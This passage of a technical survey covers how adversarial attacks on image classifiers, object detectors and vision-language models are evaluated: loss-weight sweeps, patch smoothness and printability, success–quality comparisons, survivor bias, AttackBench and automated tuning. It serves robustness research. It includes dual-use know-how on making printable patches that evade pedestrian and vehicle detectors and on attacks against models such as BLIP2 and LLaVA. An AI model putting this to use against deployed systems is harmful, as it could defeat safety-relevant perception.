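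Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that the value term has much larger gradients than the attention term and dominates even at a weight of 0.1. If so, the two terms balance at some smaller weight, and the sweep skipped the range of weights where detection falls.

The flat stretch must also end somewhere above λv = 5, at least on BLIP2-T5. As λv grows, the attack approaches one that uses the value term alone, which left detection at 10.7%. On a third model, LLaVA, detection was 1.7% with both terms and 58.3% with the value term alone. Too large a λv would therefore weaken the attack considerably on LLaVA, but the λv sweep did not include that model.

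VIP also has a sharp optimum in how many of the encoder's first layers its loss includes, a number the user chooses. Leaving out a layer gives its terms zero weight, so varying this number is a coarse weight sweep. On BLIP2-T5, detection was 11.0% with 8 layers, 6.5% with 16 and 6.1% with 24, but 65.4% with 32. Someone who stopped at 24 would have seen detection fall at each step and might have expected more layers to help. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues think the attack fails with 32 layers because, in the late layers, the information at each position no longer comes mainly from one patch of the image.

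### Smoothness and printability in patches

An adversarial patch changes one region of the image, often without any limit on the size of each pixel change. If the attacker wants to print the patch, it also has to survive the printer and the camera. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) adds two terms for this purpose:

- **Total variation (TV)** measures roughness. For each pixel value p, with r to its right and b below it, compute √((r − p)² + (b − p)²), then average over the patch.
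- **The non-printability score (NPS)** is the average distance between the patch's colours and colours that the printer can produce.

These terms can conflict. Suppose a printer produces only black (0) and white (1). A black-and-white checkerboard has an NPS of 0, but its TV is √2 at every pixel away from the edges, the highest value possible. A flat mid-grey patch has a TV of 0 but an NPS of 0.5. A plain white patch scores 0 on both, but it is unlikely to fool a detector, so large enough weights on the two terms will make the attack fail.

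*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) varies the weight γ on the TV term. Adding the term substantially strengthened the attack, with the best results at γ = 1.0 in one test condition and 2.5 in another. At higher weights the attack gradually weakened, and at γ = 40 the patch was almost a single colour. Some smoothing helps, perhaps because the detector loses fine detail anyway when the patch appears small.

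Whether an attack needs a smoothness term also depends on the detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) removes parts of an attack one at a time. The attack trains its patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and SSD is used only for testing. The table gives detection scores, where lower means a stronger attack.

| Version | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
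|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Without dynamic weighting | 23.9 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| Without the TV term | 25.0 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| Without the classification term | 23.3 | 34.2 | 30.3 |

Dynamic weighting, which adjusts weights during the run, improves each score by less than half a point. The TV term strengthens the attack on Faster R-CNN by 8.5 points but slightly weakens it on SSD. Someone who tested only SSD would conclude that the attack is better without either the TV or the classification term.

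Increasing the weight on a distortion term can make the image worse. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, make digital patches that are meant to be invisible. Two terms of their loss push the model towards the target label and away from the correct one. A third, with weight w₃, penalises changes where people would notice them most. As they raised w₃, image quality first improved while the success rate fell slightly, but beyond a certain point both got worse. According to them, the distortion term had begun to dominate, so the attack needed more steps to succeed, and the extra steps moved the patch further from the original image.

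### How weights interact with other settings

Dutta and Zhang's result depends on the number of steps as well as on w₃. Image A from the previous section shows how the learning rate and the number of steps affect a weight. Its true threshold is c = 0.5, where c multiplies the attack loss. Gradient descent approaches the minimum gradually, though, and a short run may stop before the label flips. With learning rate η and T steps, the smallest c that succeeds is

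0.5 / (1 − (1 − 2η)ᵀ)

| Learning rate η | Smallest successful c, 10 steps | Smallest successful c, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 2.8 |

The apparent threshold varies 50-fold across the cells, even though the image and the model are the same in each. A sweep of c at η = 0.001 with 10 steps mostly measures how far the optimiser can move.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) varied a loss weight and the learning rate together. The attacks were on tables of personal data, not images, but their objective has the Carlini–Wagner form. Raising the weight on the attack loss from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and nearly doubled the size of the perturbation. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack could run out of steps before it reached the decision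 boundary.

In some attacks, the loss weights and the learning rate both affect the step size. Dutta and Zhang's update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so multiplying all three of their weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. In an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, scaling all the weights equally doesn't change the update, so only their ratios matter.

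β in ST depends on the step size α in a similar way. Dai and colleagues choose β so that αβ is close to 1, which gives β = 160 for most attacks and 128 for PGD, whose steps are 25% larger. Their simplified model of the updates, which leaves out the attack's gradient and the projections, becomes unstable when αβ exceeds 4/3, or β exceeds about 212. The sweep found values up to 260 usable. Dai and colleagues credit the projections with extra stability, and ten steps also leave little time for an instability to grow.

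**A perturbation budget can hide the effect of a distortion penalty.** Suppose an attack changes one pixel value by δ levels, each level increases the attack loss by 1, and the distortion penalty is λδ². The attack maximises δ − λδ², so without a budget it would choose δ = 1/(2λ), which is 12.5 levels at λ = 0.04. With a budget of 8/255, the attack stops at 8 levels for every λ up to 0.0625, so a sweep below that value would make the weight look irrelevant. With a budget of 16/255, the weight starts to matter at λ = 0.031.

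The choice of measurement can also hide the effect. In most of Dai and colleagues' results, the realised L∞ norm equals the budget with and without ST, even though λ̄ weights that norm in the loss. The penalty seems to work by reducing the number of values at the cap. PSNR does show the difference. It rises from 26.9 dB for MI to 29.5 dB with ST, as the root-mean-square change falls from about 11.5 levels to 8.6.

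**Changing one weight at a time can miss the best combination, especially when several terms have to work together.** For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) weights three attack terms, which lower the detector's confidence, disturb its boxes, and interfere with the step that removes duplicate boxes. The paper concludes from its sweeps that a stable attack needs all three.

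Imagine an attack that must hide two objects in each photograph, with weight a on hiding the first and b on hiding the second. Each object has a threshold weight, as in the previous section, and the two thresholds in any one image are equal. They are at most 0.1 in 10% of the images, at most 1 in 50% and at most 10 in 90%. If the attack succeeds only when it hides both objects, the success rates are:

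| | b = 0.1 | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| a = 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 10 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Raising both loss weights, a and b, from 1 to 10 increases the attack's success rate from 50% to 90%, but raising either one alone leaves it at 50%. A researcher who varies only one weight at a time from a = b = 1 might therefore wrongly report that the attack is insensitive to both weights above 1.

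### Designing a sweep

It helps to check that the attack has enough steps before varying a weight, because otherwise the sweep partly measures the optimiser. Comparing the lengths of the gradients on a few images then gives an estimate of the weight at which the new term balances the others. If the new term's gradient is 50 times as long as that of the others combined, they balance at a weight of about 0.02. A squared distortion term has zero gradient at the clean image, so for that term the comparison works only after a few steps. Gradients also change during an attack, so the estimated weight is only a starting point.

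The values tested for a loss weight are best spaced by a constant factor. Fifty evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 5.0 would put only nine below 1, although going from 0.1 to 1 is a larger proportional change than going from 1 to 5. Factors of about three are usually fine enough, so nine runs at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 can cover a 10,000-fold range.

Two extra runs show whether the range of weights is wide enough. One sets the weight to zero, and the other removes all the other loss terms, as if the weight were infinite. The sweep should extend in both directions until its results approach those of these runs or the attack fails. If the results jump between neighbouring values, the sweep needs more values between them. The VIP sweep would need more weights between 0 and 0.1 and others above 5.

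A full grid search over the loss weights soon takes too much compute. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker et al., 2026) describes an attack with five weights that takes 48 GPU-hours to train, so testing five values of each weight would take 3,125 runs and 150,000 GPU-hours. Twenty random combinations would take 960 GPU-hours and could still show that the weights work better together. Repeating a few of these runs at a second perturbation budget checks whether the first budget was masking the effect of a loss term.

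Every run should record image quality as well as success, which alone would have missed most of what λ̄ does.

### When is an attack insensitive to its weights?

Ishmam and colleagues conclude in *LAMP* that their attack is not highly sensitive to the weights of its five loss terms. The attack learns perturbations that work on any image and disrupt models that read several images at once. With two of the weights set to 1.2 and the rest to 1, it succeeded on 73.4% of the Mantis-Eval test. With all five set to 1, it succeeded on 72.9%.

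These two runs can't support that conclusion. Two of the weights changed by a sixth, and the others didn't change. Mantis-Eval has 217 questions, so the difference is about one question. Removing the two terms lowered success by 5 points on Mantis-Eval, 8 on a second test and 11 on a third, so their weights matter somewhere between 0 and 1.2.

Ishmam and colleagues also report that the gradients of these two terms are almost at right angles to those of the others, which they take as a sign of minimal interference. But when the step length is limited, moving further along one gradient still means moving less far along another at right angles to it. If two such gradients are equally long, equal weights give each term 71% of the progress it would make alone, while a weight ratio of 10 to 1 gives them 99.5% and 10%.

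A paper that claims its attack is insensitive to the loss weights should report the range of weights, the models, the budget and the largest change in the results. The VIP data support such a claim for λv between 0.1 and 5 with no cap, where detection varied by at most one point on both Instruct-BLIP and BLIP2-T5. The test should also use settings where success is well below saturation, unlike the standard settings of Dutta and Zhang's attack, where it reaches 99.4%.

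The test set must be large enough to reveal a difference that matters. If a change of weights alters the outcome on one question in ten, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points with Mantis-Eval's 217 questions. It would be about 0.4 points with the 6,967 questions in NLVR2, which Ishmam and colleagues also used.

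## How can attacks with different budgets and weights be compared?

Attacks can be compared by their success rate and image quality, even when their settings, such as a budget of 8/255 and a weight of c = 1 on the attack loss, have no common scale. An evaluator can vary whichever setting an attack has, measure success and quality at each value, and plot success rate against a perceptual metric. This gives each attack a success–quality curve, and the curves can be compared whether the setting varied was ε, c or λ.

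Suppose two invented attacks, A and B, each run at three budgets:

| Budget | A: success | A: LPIPS | B: success | B: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 20% | 0.02 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 8/255 | 40% | 0.06 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 16/255 | 60% | 0.18 | 85% | 0.28 |

An equal-budget comparison measures what each attack achieves under the same cap. At 8/255, B succeeds more often but damages the images more. This comparison suits a defender who has promised that a model withstands any change up to that cap.

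A matched-success comparison measures how much distortion each attack needs to reach the same success rate. For 40% success, A needs a budget of 8/255 and an LPIPS of 0.06, while B needs 4/255 and 0.04.

The third option is to compare success rates at equal image quality. At an LPIPS of 0.10, B succeeds on 65% of images and A on about 47%, estimated by linear interpolation between A's two nearest points. B looks worse than A at every shared budget but better in the other two comparisons.

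When attacks are compared at equal image quality, the budget each one gets depends on the quality metric. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255, RFA had a better SSIM than PGD but a much worse PSNR. Matching the two on SSIM would allow RFA a budget above 16/255, while matching them on PSNR would reduce it to between 10/255 and 11/255.

### When does one attack dominate another?

One configuration dominates another if it is no worse on success or quality and better on at least one of them. One attack dominates another if every configuration of the second is dominated by some configuration of the first. With LPIPS on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis, the dominating attack's curve lies above and to the left of the other.

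One attack can dominate another only over the range that both reach. Attack A stops at 60% in the table, so the data don't show how its images would compare with B's at 85%.

Testing an attack with several settings produces a cloud of points. The attack's curve is the outer edge of that cloud, called the Pareto frontier, which consists of the configurations that no other configuration of the same attack dominates. An attack tested with more configurations is more likely to get a good point on the frontier by chance, so a comparison is fair only if both attacks are tested with a similar number.

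Curves can also cross. Zhao and colleagues' results on the vision transformer ViT contain an example, with the momentum attack MI and the generator-based attack GAP:

| Attack | Success at 8/255 | LPIPS at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 17.3% | 0.104 | 31.4% | 0.290 |
| GAP | 14.7% | 0.125 | 34.8% | 0.285 |

MI dominates GAP at the smaller budget, but the reverse is true at the larger one. Straight lines joining each attack's points cross at about 25% success and an LPIPS of 0.21, but this estimate is rough because each attack has only two points.

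When the curves cross, neither attack is better overall, and a report should state the range where each one is better. On ViT, MI gives cleaner images at low success rates and GAP does at higher ones. A single summary number, such as the area under each curve, would hide this difference by ranking one attack above the other.

The conclusion also depends on the target model and the metric. On ViT, the same reversal appears with PSNR, SSIM and colour difference, but MI does better on FID at both budgets. On DenseNet-121, MI succeeds more often than GAP at both budgets.

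### Are strong transfer attacks more visible than PGD?

Zhao and colleagues found almost every transfer attack more visible than PGD at a budget of 16/255, and concluded that current attacks sacrifice imperceptibility for transfer success. Dai and colleagues replied in 2026 that this compares a weak attack with strong ones. In their tests at 16/255, PGD's average success is 32%, while OPS reaches 96%. Their curves show that stronger attacks reach 32% success at much smaller budgets, and that they score better than PGD on imperceptibility at that success rate.

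MI needs a perturbation budget of 22/255 to reach about 50% success. MDCSMEF, which averages gradients from points around the current image and takes smaller steps over time, needs only 6/255.

These averages include the white-box surrogate, which adds 12.5 points if the attack always fools it. The surrogate's contribution probably varies little between attacks, so two attacks with the same average should have similar transfer rates. In *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), plain PGD fooled a ResNet-50, the same type of network as the surrogate, on every image at 2/255, the smallest budget in Dai and colleagues' sweep. The labels still overstate the transfer rates, since an average of 50% means about 43% on the seven real targets.

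Zhao and colleagues' own tables provide a check that doesn't use the surrogate. The table below compares PGD at 16/255 with three attacks that have half its budget.

| Attack and budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 dB | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI, 8/255 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 33.4 dB | 0.062 | 35.8 |
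| FIA, 8/255 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 26.2% | 31.9 dB | 0.086 | 85.8 |
| MI, 8/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 17.3% | 32.1 dB | 0.104 | 20.2 |

Dai and colleagues are right about six of the attacks. DI wins on three targets and nearly ties on ViT. FIA, NAA, IAA, GAPF and one of the two versions of RFA win on all four. All six attacks score better than PGD on every quality metric except FID, which may reflect little of what people see.

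The reply doesn't extend to every transfer attack. MI at 8/255 succeeds less often than PGD at 16/255 on all four targets, so it needs a budget above 8/255 to match PGD. On DenseNet-121, linear interpolation between MI's two measured points gives an LPIPS of about 0.23 at PGD's success rate of 79.6%, compared with 0.175 for PGD. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because success levels off as the budget grows. On ViT, the same calculation gives 0.155, which favours MI. AA, an attack on the network's internal features, does worse still. At 16/255 on DenseNet-121, it has fewer successes than PGD and a higher LPIPS.

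Neither paper tested matched images on people. Dai and colleagues use nine metrics and acknowledge that a human study is still needed. Zhao and colleagues' judges compared images at equal budgets. Wang and colleagues' volunteers did rate images matched at about 39% success, but that experiment compared ordinary momentum with perceptually adjusted versions of it. A direct test would show viewers FIA images at 8/255 beside PGD images at 16/255. It would be surprising if they preferred the PGD images, given the size of the LPIPS gap.

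Both findings can hold because a more efficient attack can either fool more models than PGD at the same budget, often with more visible damage, or fool as many models at a smaller budget and leave cleaner images. Zhao and colleagues measured the first case, and Dai and colleagues measured the second.

Each side also claims slightly too much. Results at a shared budget can't show that strong attacks have to give up image quality to transfer well. Dai and colleagues go too far in calling PGD's advantage an artefact, because OPS at 16/255 does produce worse images than PGD, with an LPIPS of 0.293 against 0.155. A transfer attacker also can't see how the target responds, so doesn't know which smaller budget would have been enough. Only an evaluator with the target's results can match the attacks' success rates exactly.

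Comparing attacks at the same success rate can completely change their ranking. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, Dai and colleagues compared three attacks designed for stealth with two strong attacks that use their own method, ST. At about 63% success, the stealth attacks had higher LPIPS (0.320 for PS Attack, 0.162 for TESSER and 0.156 for CAME) than the strong attacks (0.113 for MDCSMEF with ST and 0.042 for OPS with ST). The low LPIPS of OPS with ST may be largely due to OPS itself, which needs little of the budget to reach 63% success.

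### Is a new penalty just a smaller budget?

Adding a distortion term to an attack nearly always improves the images, but lowering ε does too, without a new method. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, halving PGD's budget lowered both LPIPS and attack success. If adding a penalty to PGD at 16/255 produced the same two reductions, the penalty would have no advantage over a smaller budget.

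The control is to run the old attack, which lacks the penalty, over a range of smaller budgets. The penalty is useful only where the new attack's points lie above the resulting curve.

Dai and colleagues ran the test for STMI, which is MI with ST added. They varied the budget of both attacks from 2/255 to 32/255, and STMI's curve was better throughout on all eight plotted metrics. The results at 16/255 in the previous section had already made it unlikely that adding ST only has the effect of a smaller budget, because STMI had both a lower LPIPS and a slightly higher success rate than MI. A smaller budget would improve MI's images but lower its success rate further. The λ̄ sweep passed the same test.

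Tuning λ̄ on the evaluation images could make STMI's results look slightly better, but tuning one number is unlikely to account for a 31% drop in LPIPS over 1,000 images. The benefit of ST depends on the attack it modifies. STMI reaches 50% success at a budget of 20/255, compared with 22/255 for MI, but MDCSMEF needs 6/255 with or without ST.

Li and colleagues' results allow the same control for white-box attacks designed to be imperceptible. AdvDrop removes fine detail from the image, SSAH attacks the network's features while restricting which frequencies change, and PerC-AL minimises a colour distance. All figures are for attacks on ResNet-50.

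| Attack | Success | L2 norm | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 96.8% | 3.17 | 41.9 dB | 0.9872 |
| SSAH | 99.7% | 2.65 | 43.7 dB | 0.9911 |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 2.05 | 46.4 dB | 0.9894 |
| Plain PGD, 2/255, 100 steps | 100% | 2.44 | 44.0 dB | 0.9873 |
| PGD-Imp, 8/255 | 100% | 0.89 | 52.9 dB | 0.9988 |

Plain PGD at 2/255 matches or beats AdvDrop on every measure and beats SSAH on all but SSIM. PerC-AL preserves image quality better than PGD but succeeds slightly less often. Li and colleagues don't report LPIPS for plain PGD, and the specialised attacks might score better on it. But on an undefended network, lowering ε in plain PGD was enough to achieve most of their apparent stealth.

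Li and colleagues' PGD-Imp changes only PGD's step sizes and stopping rule. The steps start near zero and grow, and they add up to the budget. Once the change is large enough to survive rounding to whole pixel levels, the attack checks the rounded image after every step and stops as soon as that image fools the model. Its largest actual change was one level, although the budget was eight. An equal-budget comparison at 8/255 would therefore set PGD-Imp beside attacks whose largest change is eight times as big.

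### Matching the realised perturbation

Attacks with the same budget can use different amounts of it, so a study may also need to match the size of the actual changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) does this for attacks that limit the L1 norm. It caps each pixel value while keeping the L1 budget fixed.

A capped perturbation might look more spread out simply because it is smaller in total. To rule this out, the researchers recorded the L1 norm of every successful capped perturbation, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The L1 norms of the two perturbations almost always matched to within 0.001%.

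They also measured how widely each perturbation was spread, using

effective support = (L1 norm)² / (L2 norm)²

A perturbation that changes ten values by the same amount has an effective support of 10, while one that changes a single value has an effective support of 1, however large the change.

For one attack, APGD-L1, on ResNet-50 with a cap of 4/255, the median effective support was about 1,770 values, compared with 215 for uncapped perturbations of equal size. The median largest change was 4 levels with the cap and 117 without it. The cap therefore spreads the perturbation out as well as shrinking it. The size-matched uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of the images counted, which exclude every image on which the capped attack had failed.

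In a separate test of image quality, the cap lowered success from 89.4% to 85.5% and median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049. On the images where both the capped and uncapped attacks succeeded, the capped attack still had lower LPIPS, with a median difference of about 0.010. Two other L1 attacks showed smaller differences in the same direction.

The quality test didn't also match the perturbations by L1 size, so some of the LPIPS gain may come from a smaller total change. Computing LPIPS on the size-matched pairs would test this.

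The study compares each capped attack with the same attack without a cap, which can be a weak baseline. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack could have made any of the changes that worked with the cap, so its search must have missed many of them. With a cap of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of images, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate in the sweep.

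Comparing attacks under a common cap requires rerunning them with that cap enforced. On CIFAR-10, clipping finished perturbations from the minimum-norm attack FMN to 16/255 reduced the success rate to 3.8%. Enforcing the same cap during the attack gave about 92%, because the optimiser could make up for the capped changes by altering other pixel values.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers average distortion over successful attacks only. This rewards an attack for failing on hard images, an effect known as survivor bias. The tests behind the Carlini–Wagner attack show how strong this bias can be. The table compares two attack losses on MNIST digits, one based on the margin between probabilities and the other on the margin between logits. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks and the success rate.

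| Target label | Probability margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 4.55 at 80% | 1.94 at 100% |
| Random | 3.22 at 44% | 3.47 at 100% |
| Hardest for each image | 2.93 at 18% | 6.03 at 100% |

For the hardest targets, the probability margin succeeded on only 18% of attempts, probably the easiest ones, which biases its mean distance downward (2.93, against 6.03 for the logit margin). The same bias is visible in the first column, where the mean distance falls as the task gets harder because more of the difficult images drop out of the average. With the logit margin, every attempt succeeds and the distance rises as expected.

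The bias can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the earlier example, five images need changes of at least 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 levels, so a perfect attack averages 4.8 levels. A poor attack succeeds only on the first two images and makes changes twice as large as necessary. Its changes of 2 and 4 levels average 3, so it looks better than the perfect attack.

Comparing only the two images where both attacks succeed ranks the attacks correctly, with averages of 1.5 and 3 levels. The capped L1 study compared quality this way. This comparison leaves out the three images on which only the perfect attack can succeed, so a report should also give both success rates.

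Another solution is to count each failure as an infinitely large change and report the median. The perfect attack's median is 3 levels, and the poor attack's is infinite because it fails on most images. Comparing the attacks at equal success rates also reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because two attacks with 40% success may fool the model on different images, and one set may be easier to attack.

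### Counting success only when the image passes a quality test

Average image quality and success rate can hide whether the images that fool the model are also the high-quality ones. Suppose attack X fools a model on two of four images, both with an LPIPS of 0.30, and fails on the other two, which have an LPIPS of 0.02. Attack Y also fools the model on two images, but those have an LPIPS of 0.05 and its failures have 0.27. Both attacks have a 50% success rate and a mean LPIPS of 0.16. If an attack counts as successful only when LPIPS is at most 0.10, X's success rate is 0% and Y's is 50%.

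Thresholded success with a limit t is

S(t) = share of attacked images that fool the model and have LPIPS ≤ t

With SSIM, the condition becomes SSIM ≥ t, because higher values are better.

Decision-based attacks need some limit of this kind because they start from an image that already fools the model, so without a limit they would succeed every time. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports high success under strict perceptual limits for one such attack. The attack compresses the image with an autoencoder and searches for a small change to the compressed version. It then decodes the compressed image with and without that change and adds only the difference to the original, which keeps most of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. The paper reports an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01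 after 5,000 queries.

Thresholded success depends on an arbitrary threshold, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An evaluator can plot S(t) over a range of thresholds without rerunning the attacks. The threshold should also use a metric that the attack doesn't optimise.

To score a fixed-budget attack fairly, the evaluator should run it at several budgets and report the best result. Most PGD images at 16/255 might exceed an LPIPS limit of 0.10, while the same attack at 8/255 would stay well below it and still fool many models. A transfer attack should use one budget for the whole test set, because picking the best budget for each image would require the target model's outputs.

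### The case for one fixed budget

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses one fixed budget for each combination of dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. It ranks models by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks.

A fixed budget suits this purpose because the defender states in advance which changes the model should withstand, and the test checks that claim. Adjusting the budget until attacks succeed equally often on every model would give each model a different budget, and the test would no longer check the claim. A fixed budget also prevents anyone from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results, and it lets others repeat the test. The capped L1 study, which took several of its models from RobustBench, says that fixed budgets make comparisons reproducible.

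A ranking made at a fixed budget holds only at that budget, as the crossing curves of PGD-AT and TRADES showed earlier. When researchers compare attacks instead of models, a fixed budget also gives no credit for smaller changes. An attack that succeeds with changes of three levels scores no higher at 8/255 than one that uses all eight. This gives designers an incentive to use the whole budget, even on images where a much smaller change would have worked.

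## How should an attack's hyperparameters be chosen?

A comparison at equal budget or equal image quality can still rank two attacks wrongly if one of them runs with better settings. The transfer attacks DI and VT are an example. Both alter the image slightly before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation depends less on the surrogate's quirks. DI resizes and pads the image at random, while VT adds random noise. Either attack can process several altered copies per step and combine their gradients, but earlier studies often gave newer attacks more copies than older ones. Zhao and colleagues tested both with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target:

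| Attack | Copies per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

DI is almost eight points better than VT when both use 20 copies, although VT looks better in the first two rows. Each copy needs its own gradient, so VT also used about 20 times as much computation per step as DI in those rows. Zhao and colleagues judged that only about half of the comparisons in earlier transfer papers were fair.

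Two attacks can use the same computation per run and still be tuned unequally. For example, a researcher might try 50 configurations of a new attack but run the older one once, with its default settings. Tuning effort is equal when both attacks get the same number of trials on the same images and the researcher uses the same criterion to choose each attack's best configuration.

### Equal compute in AttackBench

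AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. Forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient, both count, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change to the image, because some attacks return their last image instead of their best one.

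Fixed-budget attacks have to split their allowance among ten runs at different perturbation budgets. For L∞ attacks, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed the smallest budget that works, then narrows the bracket by binary search.

The benchmark's optimality score compares areas under curves of accuracy against budget:

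score = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve. A* is the area under the best known curve, which uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. B is the area if accuracy stayed at its clean value. All three areas stop at the budget where the best known curve reaches zero.

Suppose a model labels three images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2, 4 and 6 levels. The areas are computed only up to 6 levels, so B is 6, and A* is the mean of the three changes, 4. An attack that needs changes of 3, 4 and 9 levels has an area of 4.33, because changes above 6 count as 6. Its score is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or 83%.

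The formula gives the hardest images little weight. In the example, an attack that failed completely on the third image would also score 83%. One very resistant image can also give every attack a high score. If nearly all images need 5 levels but one needs 60, an attack that always makes changes twice as large as necessary still scores about 91%. Attacks with scores in the nineties can therefore differ considerably in efficiency.

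Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments in total, but their breakdown adds up to 650. The best attack was σ-zero in the L0 norm, DDN in L2, and a targeted version of APGD in L∞. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. None scored 100% either, so a combination of attacks would find smaller changes than any single attack.

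Default settings had large effects on scores. On CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in the ART library. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts used up the allowance before the search reached small perturbation budgets.

On ImageNet in the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different attack losses by default, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *HO-FMN*, switching APGD between the same two losses changed the accuracy of three other ImageNet models by at most 1.5 points, and the original code's loss was slightly stronger.

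AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes and runs it with its default settings, without tuning. This probably hurts attacks designed for long runs. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally takes up to 10,000 steps for each value of c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it, and its default learning rate may not suit such a short run. The results therefore show which attacks work well with default settings and 2,000 passes.

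### What does a search for better settings gain?

*HO-FMN* tunes the minimum-norm attack FMN automatically for each model. The options are three attack losses and four ways of updating the perturbation: gradient descent with either of two step-size schedules, and the optimisers Adam and AdaMax. Each of the 12 combinations has its own numerical settings, such as the learning rate and momentum.

For each combination, the method searches the numerical settings by Bayesian optimisation:

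1. Run the attack with eight settings spread across the allowed ranges, and record the median successful change for each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the next setting where the predicted median is low or the uncertainty is high, run the attack and refit the model.
4. Stop after 32 trials and keep the setting with the lowest median.

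The researchers tested the tuned attacks on 12 models trained to resist attacks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using 1,000 images not used in the tuning. On every model, the combination that ranked first in tuning lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than FMN's default settings did. The table gives average accuracy on the nine CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

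| Attack | Average accuracy | Against the better APGD version |
|---|---|---|
| FMN, default settings | 68.1% | Loses on all 9 models |
| APGD, better of two losses on each model | 65.7% | – |
| Tuned FMN, combination ranked first | 65.5% | Wins 4, ties 1, loses 4 |
| Tuned FMN, best of the top three | 65.2% | Wins 7, loses 2 |

The paper says that tuned FMN beats APGD on all but two of these models. That count uses the last row, where the best of three combinations is chosen using the test results. With the choice fixed in advance, the two attacks are about even. The APGD figures also involve a choice between two versions, made on the test images. On the ImageNet models, the first-ranked combination beat APGD all three times, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Tuning clearly improves FMN, but leaves it little better than APGD, which needs no tuning.

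The search could probably do somewhat better. It minimised the median change, which was 11 to 13 levels for the winning CIFAR-10 settings, while the test measured accuracy at 8 levels. For three of the 12 models, the winning learning rate was also at the edge of the allowed range, so the best value may lie outside it.

Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single run of the attack on a batch of 128 images. At that rate, tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes per model. The paper's timing comparison excludes tuning time. It shows that tuned FMN produces a full success–budget curve in about 5 seconds per batch, while APGD needs 18 to 20 seconds for five runs at different budgets. Tuned FMN therefore saves about 14 seconds per batch, which makes up for the time spent tuning one combination after roughly 2,400 images. Making up for the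 time spent tuning all 12 would take about 28,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

A user can avoid most of that work. One combination, gradient descent with a smoothly decaying step size and the DLR loss, was in the top three for all nine CIFAR-10 models and came first on six. DLR is a scaled margin like the one in ALMA, so it doesn't depend on the size of the logits. This makes it easier to find a step size that works on many models.

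### AutoAttack: settings fixed in advance

AutoAttack avoids the tuning problem by leaving the user almost nothing to set except the budget. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as a set of four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed at particular wrong labels
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aimed at particular wrong labels
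- Square, which uses the model's scores but no gradients

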